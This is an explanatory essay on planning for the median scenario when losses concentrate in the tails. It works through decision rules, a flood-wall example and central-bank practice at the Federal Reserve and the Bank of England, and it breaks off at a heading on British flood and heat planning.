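# Planning for the Median Scenario When Losses Concentrate in the Tails

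## What median planning is, and which decision rules would choose it

Median planning means building an organisation's main plan around a central forecast. A finance ministry budgets on the middle growth forecast, and a manufacturer orders parts for the demand its managers think most likely. The scenario that the main plan assumes, called the central case, is usually the median, the value with half of the probability on either side, or else the single most likely scenario. Most organisations also spend on a hedge, such as insurance, a reserve stock or an evacuation scheme, which does little in the central case but cuts the loss in a bad one. A hedged central plan combines a main plan for the central case with a hedge against catastrophe.

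Median planning runs into difficulty when losses concentrate in the tail, the unlikely outcomes at the far end of a probability distribution. A flood with a 10% chance can account for most of the damage a town should expect, yet a plan built for an ordinary winter leaves it out. In a fat tail, probability falls so slowly that extreme outcomes can dominate the average. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules that might settle whether it still makes sense to plan for the middle and add a hedge. A plan is coherent if some stated rule would choose it, given the organisation's own beliefs and losses.

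### Median scenario, median outcome and expected loss

Planning for the median can mean two things. A planner can take the median state of the world and choose the plan that does best in it, or work out the full range of results under each plan and their probabilities, then choose the plan with the best median result. People also confuse median planning with choosing the plan that has the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. This is a different procedure, though it gives the same answer as median planning in one special case.

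Planning for the median state and choosing the plan with the best median outcome can lead a farmer to different crops. Suppose 30% of years are dry, 40% normal and 30% wet. One crop loses nothing in a normal year and £100,000 in a dry or wet one. A hardier crop loses £20,000 whatever the weather. Normal rainfall is the median state, and the first crop does better in it. But the first crop loses £100,000 in six years out of ten, so that is its median outcome, and the hardier crop does better by that measure. The hardier crop also has the lower expected loss, £20,000 against £60,000. The two median methods agree only when every plan gets steadily worse as the uncertain quantity rises, because then the middle state produces the middle result. This is mostly true of floods but not of rainfall on a farm.

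Choosing by the median outcome is one of a family of decision rules that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1988 (*Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, 2025). Each rule ranks options by one quantile of their results, meaning the cut-off with a given share of the probability below it. The median is the 50th percentile. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gave five axioms that characterise the choices of a person who follows such a rule. The quantile a person uses expresses their attitude to risk, on a scale that runs from considering only the worst result to considering only the best, with the median in between.

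Rostek considers the median's resistance to fat tails a merit, since a few extreme outliers barely move it. This is a problem for a planner whose losses lie in the tail. A median planner treats a severe flood costing £200 million the same as one costing £200 billion, provided the probability stays below one half. Rostek warns against using the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

Median rules can also be inconsistent over time. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that a policy with the best quantile at the outset may no longer be the best one to follow once events are under way. Suppose a flood warning has a 40% chance of sounding this winter, a flood follows 60% of warnings, and no flood comes without one. In autumn the chance of a flood is 24% and the median loss is zero, so a median planner will pay nothing to keep evacuation buses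 on standby. Once the warning sounds, the chance rises to 60%, so the median outcome is a flood and the same planner would pay a great deal for the buses.

### The forecast each loss function calls for

Median planning has one clear justification, which comes from minimising expected loss. A loss function measures how bad each error or outcome is for the planner. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which single number a forecaster should report under each loss function. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the mean minimises expected loss. If it grows in proportion to the error, equally in both directions, the median does. If it grows in proportion but more steeply on one side, the best forecast is another quantile.

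A "best estimate" is ambiguous unless the loss function is stated, as Gneiting shows with 100,000 simulated daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew how the values were generated and always reported the true mean. Another, a pessimist, knew nothing about the process and said 0.05 every day. The expert had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The distribution was so skewed that its median was only 0.455 times its mean. An expert who knew that forecasts would be judged by absolute error should have reported the median, which would have scored 0.86. The ambiguity is greatest in skewed distributions, which are the ones that matter here.

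*Mean, Median and Mode from a Decision Perspective* (Holt and Scariano, 2009) describes an airline that wants to predict how many passengers will miss a daily flight. In a sample of 200 flights, the number was one on 35% of them, two on 20%, three on 5%, four on 10%, five on 10% and six on 20%. If the airline pays its consultants a bonus only for an exact forecast, they should predict one, the most common number. If it docks their fee by $50 for each seat of error, they should predict two, the median. If it docks $30 times the square of the error, they should predict three, the mean. If each no-show above the forecast cost nine times as much as each one short of it, the best forecast would be six.

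The last answer comes from the quantile rule. Let a unit of shortage cost u and a unit of excess cost o, and let F(q) be the probability that demand turns out at or below the quantity q. One more unit goes to waste with probability F(q), at a cost of o, and saves a shortage otherwise, for a gain of u. Adding units pays for as long as u × (1 − F(q)) exceeds o × F(q), so the planner should stop where

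F(q) = u / (u + o).

With u = 9 and o = 1 this is 0.9, the 90th percentile, and with u = o it is 0.5, the median. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a university handout, derives the same formula with calculus and shows that the stopping point is a minimum.

The median is right for a planner who loses as much from a unit too many as from a unit too few, and roughly right when the two losses are only mildly uneven. In a Christmas example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears leftovers for $40 in January. A missed sale loses $25 and a leftover loses $15, which puts the best order at the 62.5th percentile of demand. Demand is five (20%), six (25%), seven (30%) or eight (25%), so the shop should order seven, which is also the median. If a unit too few loses nine times as much as a unit too many, the best choice is the 90th percentile, far from the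 median, and the ratio may be far higher for a flood wall or a vaccine stockpile.

Planning for the mean instead of the median does not solve the problem. In *The Flaw of Averages*, the management scientist Sam Savage (2002) describes a drug company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic because demand averages 5,000 units a month. *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a chapter of his later book, gives the costs as $50 in spoilage for each surplus unit and $150 in air freight for each missing unit. These costs are zero in a month of exactly average demand and positive in every other month, so a forecast of zero is too low on average. Under the quantile rule, the company would stock to the 75th percentile of demand.

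Plans based on average conditions usually go wrong, which Savage calls the flaw of averages. The underlying theorem is Jensen's inequality, which he mentions in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*. If a cost function is curved, the cost at the average input generally differs from the average cost. An exception is certainty equivalence, in which squared losses and a linear system make planning for the mean exactly right; central banks have relied on it. *Flaw of Averages Trilogy* points out that a project finishes only when its last task does, so the average completion date is later than the average task lengths suggest. Medians have the same problem. If a schedule gives each of ten independent tasks its median duration, each has an even chance of finishing on time, but the chance that all ten do is below one in a thousand, so the schedule as a whole is far too optimistic.

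### Four decision rules

These results all assume that the planner has probabilities and wants the lowest expected loss, but either assumption can be false. The expected-value rule, which chooses the option with the lowest probability-weighted loss, is one of four decision rules that recur in planning under uncertainty.

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, trace two of the others to the mid-century founders of the field. Abraham Wald studied the expected-value rule for decision makers who hold probabilities over the possible states of the world. For those who do not, he suggested minimax, which ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage, Sam Savage's father, thought minimax too conservative and in 1951 proposed minimax regret. An option's regret in a given scenario is its loss minus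 the loss of the best option for that scenario, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. British electricity planners call this rule least worst regret. One of its defects is that adding an option nobody would pick can change which option it selects.

In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue for a different standard, robust satisficing. The planner decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that delivers it across the widest range of futures. Their example is a seventeen-year-old choosing a college. She can score each college on its biology department and its social life, weight the scores and add them up, but the scores are guesses and the weights may change once she gets there. They think she should instead ask how wrong her estimates could be before a given college stopped being satisfactory. The college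 with the highest score may not be the one that stays satisfactory under the largest errors.

Proponents of robust satisficing intend it for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would supply them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Analysts use computers to run candidate policies through very large numbers of possible futures and look for the conditions under which each one fails. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the approach with a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They scored each policy by its regret, so in practice robust satisficing overlaps with regret-based rules more than the definitions suggest.

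Mogensen and Thorstad raise two doubts about robust satisficing. First, comparing how wide a range of futures each option works in requires a measure of that range, and such a measure looks much like the probability distribution the planner is assumed to lack. They think this worry may have an answer. Second, they ask why a planner should settle for a good enough option instead of seeking the best option that is also robust. They look for a possible reply in the theory of approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable.

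Even in a simple problem, whether to act on the central estimate can depend on the decision rule. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) illustrates this with an urn containing an unknown share of black balls. A player draws 50 balls, with replacement, guesses the share, and loses money in proportion to the square of the error. One strategy is to guess the share in the sample, and another moves that figure a tenth of the way towards one half. The unadjusted guess has the better expected payoff for a player who thinks every share equally likely. Under either minimax or minimax regret, the player would choose the adjusted guess, because it does better where the errors are largest.

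### The flood wall

Suppose a town's winter flood will be mild (60% chance), moderate (30%) or severe (10%), and its council must choose one of four plans. All figures are in millions of pounds.

- Plan A, a small wall, costs 10. It stops a mild flood but leaves losses of 20 in a moderate one and 200 in a severe one.
- Plan B, a medium wall, costs 20 and leaves 200 in a severe flood.
- Plan C, a large wall, costs 50 and leaves no losses.
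- Plan D is the small wall plus evacuation and insurance. It costs 18 and leaves 20 in a moderate flood and 60 in a severe one.

Plan D is the hedged central plan. The table adds the cost of each plan to the flood losses that remain.

| Plan | Mild (60%) | Moderate (30%) | Severe (10%) | Expected total | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small wall | 10 | 30 | 210 | 36 | 210 | 160 |
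| B, medium wall | 20 | 20 | 220 | 40 | 220 | 170 |
| C, large wall | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| D, small wall and hedge | 18 | 38 | 78 | 30 | 78 | 28 |

Both kinds of median planning choose A, because A costs the least in the median state, a mild flood, and also has the lowest median total. But A's expected flood loss is 26, and 20 of that comes from the severe flood, which median planning leaves out.

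The expected-value rule picks D. Its hedge adds 8 to the cost of the small wall and saves 140 in a severe flood, for an expected saving of 14 at a 10% chance. Minimax picks C, whose worst total is 50. Minimax regret picks D because the council would at worst have spent 28 more than necessary, compared with 40 for the large wall and far more for the others.

Robust satisficing depends on what the council can tolerate. A ceiling of 100 in every scenario admits C and D. If the doubt is over how bad a severe flood could be, and the hedge always leaves 30% of the loss, D stays under the ceiling until the severe loss passes about 273. C stays under it whatever the severe loss, provided the wall holds. Read strictly, the rule therefore favours C, while a council that chose the acceptable plan with the lower average cost would take D. If the ceiling is below 78, only C passes. If it is raised to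 210, the small wall passes too. Mogensen and Thorstad's first doubt also applies here, because a plan's apparent robustness can depend on how the scenarios are divided. Plan A passes the ceiling of 100 in two scenarios out of three, but if the council's engineers split "severe" into five grades, each still costly enough to breach the ceiling, A passes in two out of seven even though the river is the same.

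Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to judge options by average loss alone. They require only that a decision rule respect stochastic dominance, meaning that it should never prefer an option that is worse at some quantile of loss and better at none. None of the four plans dominates another, so this requirement cannot settle the council's choice.

A is cheapest in a mild flood, B in a moderate one and C in a severe one, so a council that picks one scenario and builds for it will never choose D, the hedge. It will choose A if it plans for the median, B for the 80th percentile and C for the 95th. Only a rule that compares each plan's results across scenarios can favour D. An organisation that says it plans for the median but also buys a hedge is therefore using some other rule, even if no one there has said which.

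### When the hedge is worth having

The best plan depends on the size of the severe loss. Let that loss be L, and assume the hedge always leaves 30% of it. The expected totals become 16 + 0.1L for A, 20 + 0.1L for B, 50 for C and 24 + 0.03L for D. Plan D is cheapest only when L is between about 114 and 867. Below that range the small wall alone is cheapest, and above it the council should build the large wall. If a severe flood would cost 2,000, the expected totals are 216 for A, 84 for D and 50 for C. The hedge then saves far more money than it did before, but D is still the wrong plan because the hedge leaves 600 of the loss uncovered.

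Under minimax regret, C becomes preferable to the hedge, D, once L passes 240, where the loss left after hedging is 72. Under the expected-value rule, the switch comes only when that remaining loss reaches 260. The two rules agree at the original figure of 200 but disagree soon above it, so an organisation that can justify its hedge under one rule cannot assume that the hedge is also justified under the other.

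If L stays at 200 and probability moves from mild to severe floods, with moderate floods fixed at 30%, D is the cheapest plan on average when the chance of a severe flood is between about 5.7% and 43%. Mild stops being the median state within that range, when the chance of a severe flood reaches 20%. This is useful under deep uncertainty because the council can act before experts agree on whether the chance is 8% or 25%.

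The quality of the hedge is less forgiving. With a severe loss of 200 at a 10% chance, evacuation and insurance that left more than 120 of it would not be worth their price of 8, and the council would do better with the small wall alone. A hedged central plan is sometimes right, then, and what decides it is the size of the loss left after hedging. That is a figure many plans never state. (If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss may have no finite value at all, a possibility that has occupied climate economists.)

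### Many small risks and one large one

In his forum essay *Median utility rather than mean?*, Stuart Armstrong makes the best case for taking the median seriously as a decision rule. He suggests judging a whole policy for life instead of one choice at a time. A distribution's mean and median differ by at most its average deviation. As choices of similar size accumulate, that deviation shrinks relative to the total, so the policy with the best median gets closer to the policy with the best mean.

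Armstrong's example is the seatbelt. Each car journey carries a tiny chance of a death that a seatbelt would prevent, and wearing one is a trivial nuisance. If the chance of such a death over a lifetime of driving is below one half, a person who looks only at the median should never wear a seatbelt, which Armstrong calls ridiculous. But people also cross roads, smoke and walk near cliff edges. Together, these risks raise the chance of dying from one of them above one half, so the median planner takes nearly as many precautions as an expected-value planner would. Counting serious injuries, and then light ones, brings the two planners' choices even closer.

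The flood example behaves the same way. Suppose a national agency chooses one plan for many identical towns whose floods are independent. For one town, A has the lowest median total. For six, the median rule still chooses a bare wall, but the medium one. For seven, the chance that at least one town has a severe flood exceeds one half, and the rule switches to D. For a hundred towns, the median total under A is close to 3,600, a hundred times its expected total for one town, compared with about 3,000 under D. An insurer with thousands of small, unrelated policies can plan on medians or means and get nearly the same result.

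All of this depends on the risks being numerous, similar in size and independent. If one storm floods all hundred towns together, the agency faces a single large gamble, and its median total is lowest under A, as it was for one town. A pandemic or a major war is also a single large gamble without many comparable ones alongside it, so a median planner will spend nothing to reduce the risk while its probability is below one half. Armstrong acknowledges that his median planner ends up accepting a chance of death just under 50%. One reader of the essay objected with the example of a policy that leads to one pony, two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips, where the median outcome is one pony.

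Armstrong regards some of this indifference as an advantage because it protects a planner from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in exchange for a negligible chance of an astronomically large reward. The argument is fair for negligible probabilities, but it does not apply to a 10% chance of a flood, or to any risk that an organisation takes seriously enough to include in its plan.

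### Judging a plan without hindsight

Misallocation is spending that differs from what the organisation's own stated beliefs and losses would justify, judged without hindsight. A reviewer can test for it using what the planners wrote down before the event: the range of outcomes they thought possible, any probabilities they gave, and the losses they wanted to avoid. The plan is coherent if at least one of the rules, applied to those statements, would choose roughly what the planners bought, even if another rule would not. Money or effort was misallocated if no rule would choose it, or if the rule that justifies having a hedge would choose a much larger or smaller one.

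On the flood figures, a council that bought the large wall would spend 20 more on average than with D, and it could defend that choice by minimax. A council that bought the small wall alone would give up 6 on average. It could defend that choice only by the median rule, which would mean saying that it does not mind how large a severe loss might be. Few public bodies would put that in writing, and one that has already paid for some protection against catastrophe cannot say it at all. Where planners gave no probabilities, a fair but looser test is whether their choice holds up across the range that experts at the time thought plausible.

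This test gives less weight to what happened afterwards than public inquiries usually do. If the council chooses D and a severe flood comes, the total is 78, and someone will point out that the large wall would have cost 50. But the council put the chance of that flood at 10%, so a sound plan should look like this sort of mistake about one winter in ten. Likewise, a mild winter doesn't show that the small wall was the right choice. Outcomes are still evidence about the beliefs behind a plan. If the 10% figure were right and the winters were independent, the chance of two or more severe floods in three winters would be less than 3%, and a council that saw them and kept the figure could fairly be criticized. A single outcome is much weaker evidence, and judging plans by it is biased against hedges. In each of the three scenarios, some other plan costs less than D, so a council judged on results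 alone would be criticized every winter for choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost.

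## Central banks: setting interest rates from a central forecast

Central banks have the best argument of any organisation for planning around a single forecast. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target, which in Britain is 2% a year. A higher rate slows price rises by discouraging borrowing and spending, but this takes time. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reviews studies that put the peak effect on inflation anywhere from nine months to four years after a rate change. A central bank therefore has to act on a forecast, and under certain conditions it can act as though that forecast were certain.

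### Certainty equivalence

Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) proved this result, which economists call certainty equivalence. For it to hold, the economy must be linear, so that doubling a rate rise doubles its effect. The loss must grow with the square of the miss. Shocks must be additive, meaning they push inflation up or down by an amount that does not depend on what the bank does.

Suppose inflation will be e if the bank leaves its rate alone, where e is uncertain, with mean m and variance v. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by b points, and the inflation target is T. If the bank raises its rate by r points, its expected loss is

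E[(e − br − T)²] = (m − T − br)² + v.

The bank cannot change v, but it can bring the other term to zero by setting r = (m − T)/b, or r = y/b, where y is the fall in inflation it is aiming for. The mean is the only part of the forecast that affects this rate, so a bank that is very unsure of its forecast should set the same rate as one that is nearly certain, provided their means agree. Simon and Theil showed that this also holds for a series of decisions if the planner updates the forecast and solves the problem again at each step.

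The result justifies planning for the mean, so planning for the median fails when the forecast is skewed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an energy shock, which would put inflation at 7%, and inflation will otherwise be 2%. The median is 2%, which is the target, so a bank that plans for the median leaves its rate alone. The mean is 3%. If each one-point rise in the rate lowers inflation by half a point, the bank should raise its rate by two points, which cuts the expected squared miss from 5 to 4. The bank would then be deliberately accepting an 80% chance that inflation comes in at 1%, below the target.

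Certainty equivalence also rules out a separate hedge, because the tail affects the decision only by moving the mean. Two forecasts with the same mean call for the same rate, even if one of them includes a depression. In December 2004, in remarks reproduced by the research firm Wrightson, Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that researchers had generally assumed, for simplicity, that policymakers care only about average outcomes, whereas real policymakers also worry about unlikely events. A bank that worries about such events but has only one interest rate can protect itself only by changing its main plan, whereas the council in the flood example could keep its small wall and buy evacuation and insurance as well.

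### Relaxing the assumptions

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, thought the conditions for certainty equivalence "are never met in the real world". In *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty* (2003), he listed them as a linear economy, exact knowledge of how spending responds to interest rates, and a very specific attitude to risk.

William Brainard dropped the second of these in 1967. Suppose the effect of a one-point rise has mean b and variance s². A larger change in the rate now adds to the uncertainty about inflation, and the expected loss becomes (y − br)² + s²r² + v. Setting its derivative to zero gives

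r = by / (b² + s²),

which is smaller than y/b whenever s² is above zero. If the bank wants to lower inflation by one point, and each point on the rate is equally likely to take 0.25 or 0.75 off it, then b is 0.5 and s is 0.25. Certainty equivalence would call for a rise of 2 points, and Brainard's formula gives 1.6. The bank expects to leave a fifth of the excess inflation in place, and in return the part of its expected loss that it can control falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

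Uncertainty about policy is sometimes a reason to act early rather than cautiously. In November 2026, the Bank of England considered what to do when it does not know how quickly its rate changes work. It was concerned about second-round effects, in which workers and firms respond to higher energy prices by raising wages and other prices. It concluded that acting early against that risk may be more robust than waiting and relying on policy to work quickly.

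Squared losses can also be wrong, because they make inflation a point below target as bad as inflation a point above. If losses are instead proportional to the miss, and each point below target is three times as bad as a point above, the quantile rule implies that the bank should let inflation fall short only one time in four. With a 2% target and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, it should aim for about 2.7%. If the standard deviation doubles, it should aim for about 3.3%. The interest rate therefore depends on the spread of the forecast, which has no effect under certainty equivalence.

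Linearity fails most obviously when interest rates are near zero. People can hold cash, which pays no interest, so a central bank cannot push its rate far below zero however deep the slump. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump that would leave inflation three points under target when the bank has no room left to cut. Easing beforehand raises inflation by z points whether or not the slump comes, so the expected loss is 0.9z² + 0.1(3 − z)². This is lowest at z = 0.3, so the bank should aim 0.3 points above its target in the central case. If it had room to cut later, it could aim for its target and ease only if the slump came.

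Large shocks may also work differently from small ones. Xiao (2026), in *When the unthinkable happens*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models households and firms that must learn how strongly their central bank responds to inflation. After a large, rare oil shock, they mistakenly attribute part of the extra inflation to a weak central bank response, and their inflation expectations rise. Small shocks barely change their beliefs. US data show the same pattern, which suggests that a model fitted to ordinary years will understate how persistent inflation is after a large, rare shock.

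### The Federal Reserve's insurance against deflation

Greenspan's Federal Reserve twice set a lower rate than its central forecast called for. In the autumn of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the committee that sets US interest rates thought the American economy would keep growing well without help. It cut rates anyway because the default might set off a wider financial crisis. Greenspan called this insurance. The cut raised the risk of inflation later, but he thought the added risk was small because global competition made it hard for firms to raise prices.

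The second case was deflation, a general fall in prices. By June 2003 the committee had cut its rate to 1%, the lowest in 45 years. Demand was weak, but most baseline forecasts did not project deflation. In *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Greenspan (2004) acknowledged that the policy would have been too loose "in a world of perfect certainty". He defended it by comparing two policies. One does best if the bank's model of the economy is right but has severe consequences if the model is wrong. The other does slightly worse if the model is right but is fairly harmless if it is wrong.

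This is mostly expected-value reasoning. Greenspan multiplied the probability of a bad event by its severity, compared the result with the cost of insuring against it, and described the approach as Bayesian. But he also said the aim was to maximise the probability of achieving the Federal Reserve's goals, which is a different rule. A bank that maximises its chance of success treats a narrow miss and a depression as equally bad, and would have less reason to insure against the depression. Neither speech includes an estimate of how likely deflation was or how much damage it would do. Greenspan's explanation was that policymakers can quantify only a few risks with any confidence and must use judgement for the rest.

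Some critics at the time thought this too discretionary and wanted the Federal Reserve to follow a formula. Greenspan replied that formulas were useful as a benchmark but inadequate in events such as the 1987 stock market crash. The Federal Reserve had made contingency plans for a fall in share prices, but the crash was worse than any scenario it had considered, and Greenspan found the plans "only marginally useful".

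The more serious criticism came in 2007, when the economist John Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve had kept rates well below the level given by his formula, the Taylor rule, and that higher rates would have prevented much of the housing boom. Bernanke, by then chairman, replied in 2010 that the rule should use forecast inflation instead of current inflation, and that policy had been close to the rule when calculated that way. He added that house prices had not reliably risen more in countries with looser monetary policy, and he put more of the blame on lax mortgage lending.

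Given what the Federal Reserve believed in 2003, buying some insurance was consistent with the expected-value rule. We cannot tell whether it bought too much without the missing probability and cost. Greenspan's account of the premium was also incomplete, because it included the risk of higher consumer prices but not the risk that cheap credit would feed a financial crisis. He argued that a central bank does better to deal with the consequences of a bubble than to try to prevent one. If Taylor was right, the Federal Reserve increased the risk of a financial crisis in order to reduce another tail risk.

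Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed robust control as an alternative for a bank that does not trust its model enough to attach probabilities to the ways it might be wrong. The bank starts from its best model and imagines an opponent who may distort it in the most damaging way, within a limit on how far the distorted model can stray from the original. It then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is minimax applied to nearby models. With a limit of zero, this becomes ordinary planning with the original model. The results can be less cautious than Brainard's. In the earlier example, where raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by either 0.25 or 0.75 points, Brainard's rise of 1.6 points could leave inflation 0.6 points too high. A rise of 2 points would leave it at most 0.5 points too high or too low, so a minimax bank chooses the full 2 points.

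### Fan charts and scenarios at the Bank of England

For almost three decades the Bank of England tried to show the whole distribution of outcomes instead of adjusting one forecast for risk. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bank's fan charts, introduced in 1996, as the first explicit use of forecast distributions by a central bank to communicate risk. Bands of colour spread out from a central path, each covering a given share of the probability. The central path was the mode, or most likely outcome, as MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* notes. Mode, median and mean coincide in a symmetric distribution, but when risks were lopsided, the path that drew most attention differed from the mean, which is the forecast that certainty equivalence calls for.

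The Bank of England's governing body asked Bernanke to review its forecasting in July 2023, after large errors during the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed. Other central banks had made errors of similar size. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, concluded that the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", gave readers little information that the Bank could not convey more directly, and received little public attention. He recommended eliminating them, along with the published mean forecasts in their existing form. He wanted the Bank to discuss risks in words instead and publish alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. Scenarios could show how much harm a given risk would do, and therefore how much the Bank should do to guard against it.

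The Bank committed to acting on all twelve of his recommendations and began publishing regular scenarios in November 2025. The nature of its central projection has since changed more than once. In February 2026 the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described it as a reasonable baseline if neither of two main risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialised to a meaningful degree. A forecast that excludes the main risks in this way would be a mean or a median only by chance.

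In April 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, the Bank of England replaced the central projection with three scenarios. That month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave peak inflation as a little above 3.5% in two of them and above 6% in the third. Staff calculated what simple policy rules would recommend in each scenario, assuming that everyone knew which one was coming. The committee didn't know, so it had to judge how much to guard against the worst one. It voted 8–1 to hold the rate at 3.75%.

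The November 2026 report again has a central projection, alongside two scenarios. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% if energy prices rise sharply again, and 3.6% if demand weakens. If these were the only possibilities, the mean would be above the central projection unless weak demand was nearly four times as likely as the energy shock. For the end of 2029, the figures are 1.8%, 2.2% and 1.2%, so the weak-demand scenario is further from the central projection than the energy scenario. The results table gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether the mean is above or below the central projection, or by how much.

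The Bank also still publishes fan charts, but it now bases their width on its forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the committee no longer skews them to reflect current risks. The Bank describes those risks in separate scenarios, without giving their probabilities.

### Assigning weights to scenarios

Federal Reserve staff use the same two tools, also without connecting them. The Tealbook, their briefing document for rate-setters, contains scenarios with no probabilities attached and a forecast distribution that doesn't describe what events would lead to each outcome. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for connecting the two, and their June 2026 paper applies it to two past Tealbooks.

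The method starts with a reference distribution, p(y), which gives the probability of every value of, say, economic growth over the next year. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or expert judgement. Analysts then turn the baseline forecast and each scenario into distributions of their own, p₀(y), p₁(y) and so on. If staff have published only a single growth figure for a scenario, the analysts take the baseline's distribution and shift it to centre on that figure. They combine these distributions using weights α that add up to one:

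f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α_J p_J(y).

The next step measures how closely the mixture f resembles the reference p, using

overlap = ∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy.

Suppose a statistician sees a growth figure drawn from p. She knows both curves but not which one the figure came from, and she starts out thinking them equally likely. The overlap is the probability that she assigns, on average, to the wrong curve. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the curves are identical and she can only guess. A computer estimates the overlap from a large random sample of the reference distribution and searches for the weights that make it as large as possible. A small penalty stops any weight from falling to zero, and a constraint prevents any scenario from outweighing the baseline. The further the resulting overlap is below 0.5, the worse the scenarios, taken together, cover the risks in the reference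 distribution.

In December 2007, as a severe recession was beginning, a reference distribution from staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who dealt with Wall Street firms daily, implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over 2008. Another, from a survey of professional forecasters, implied a 7% chance. The table gives the weights for the Tealbook's scenarios under each distribution, omitting one scenario whose growth forecast duplicated another's.

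| Tealbook scenario, December 2007 | Growth in 2008 (%) | Weight, New York Fed | Weight, forecasters' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| More room to grow | 1.9 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
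| Market-based interest rate | 1.6 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| *Overlap of the mixture (maximum 0.5)* | | *0.430* | *0.452* |

The credit crunch gets almost a quarter of the weight under the New York distribution and about 1% under the survey. But the mixture still matches the New York distribution poorly, and only a little better than the baseline does alone (0.396), because the scenarios were not severe enough. The housing scenario gets almost no weight under either distribution. Adrian and colleagues explain that this scenario was too close to the baseline to represent the tail, so its low weight does not mean housing is a minor risk. Given their own concerns about credit, the staff misdirected some of their effort to variations near the centre when they needed a scenario worse than a credit crunch with growth of −0.4%.

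The identical weights in the table come from the constraint that no scenario may outweigh the baseline. The credit crunch scenario is at that limit, so its weight of 0.238 reflects the constraint as well as the New York staff's fears. When the survey is used, "more room to grow" alone has an overlap of 0.469, better than the whole mixture. Adrian and colleagues impose the constraint because of the baseline's institutional role, but this makes the method favor the central case it is meant to test.

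In the calmer conditions of December 2018, the scenarios covered the risks much better. Their overlap with a New York Fed distribution was 0.492. The baseline had a weight of about 48%, a financial recession 7%, a stronger supply side 15%, and two milder downside scenarios a combined 30%. The Federal Reserve Board's own distribution lay very close to the baseline, which received a weight of 87% when that distribution was used. The scenarios were harder to fit when inflation was considered together with growth. The overlap with the New York distribution fell to 0.477, and the baseline and a foreign slowdown each received a weight of 37.6%.

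A weight of 7% on a financial recession measures how much that scenario helps to reproduce the reference distribution, given the other scenarios. It is not generally a probability. The weights would be probabilities if all the distributions came from one model and the scenarios covered every possibility without overlapping, but real scenarios seldom do. If the reference distribution understates the tail, the weights will understate it too. Adrian and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with several reference distributions and reporting the range.

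They also stress that the method does not determine policy, and their figures for 2007 show how much is left to the committee's judgment. Judging by its published parameters, the curve they fitted to the New York distribution has a mean of about 1.4% and a median of about 1.7%, compared with the Tealbook baseline of 1.3%. A bank following certainty equivalence would therefore have seen almost no reason to depart from the baseline, and a median planner would have been more optimistic about 2008 than the staff were. The New York economists' warning concerned only the tail, so it could change the interest rate only if the committee thought a deep recession disproportionately harmful or hard to reverse. The committee did guard against that risk to some extent. In September 2007 it cut its rate by half a point to prevent harm from the turmoil in financial markets, and by 11 December it had cut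 by another half point.

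## Flood and heat planning in Britain: prepare for 2°C, consider 4°C

Flood walls and hospitals are used for decades, while the climate warms by an amount that nobody can forecast closely. Misjudging the tail is therefore harder to correct here than in monetary policy, where a central bank can change its interest rate at the next meeting. The Climate Change Committee (2025), which advises the British government under the Climate Change Act, recommended something close to a hedged central plan in an October letter to the minister Emma Hardy. It advised the country to prepare, at a minimum, for the weather extremes that would come with 2°C of global warming above preindustrial levels by 2050, and to consider 4°C by 2100. The Committee gave the same advice in May 2026 in *A Well-Adapted UK*, whose executive summary is reprinted in Highland Council's *Fourth Climate Change Risk Assessment* (2026).

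### A median used as a floor

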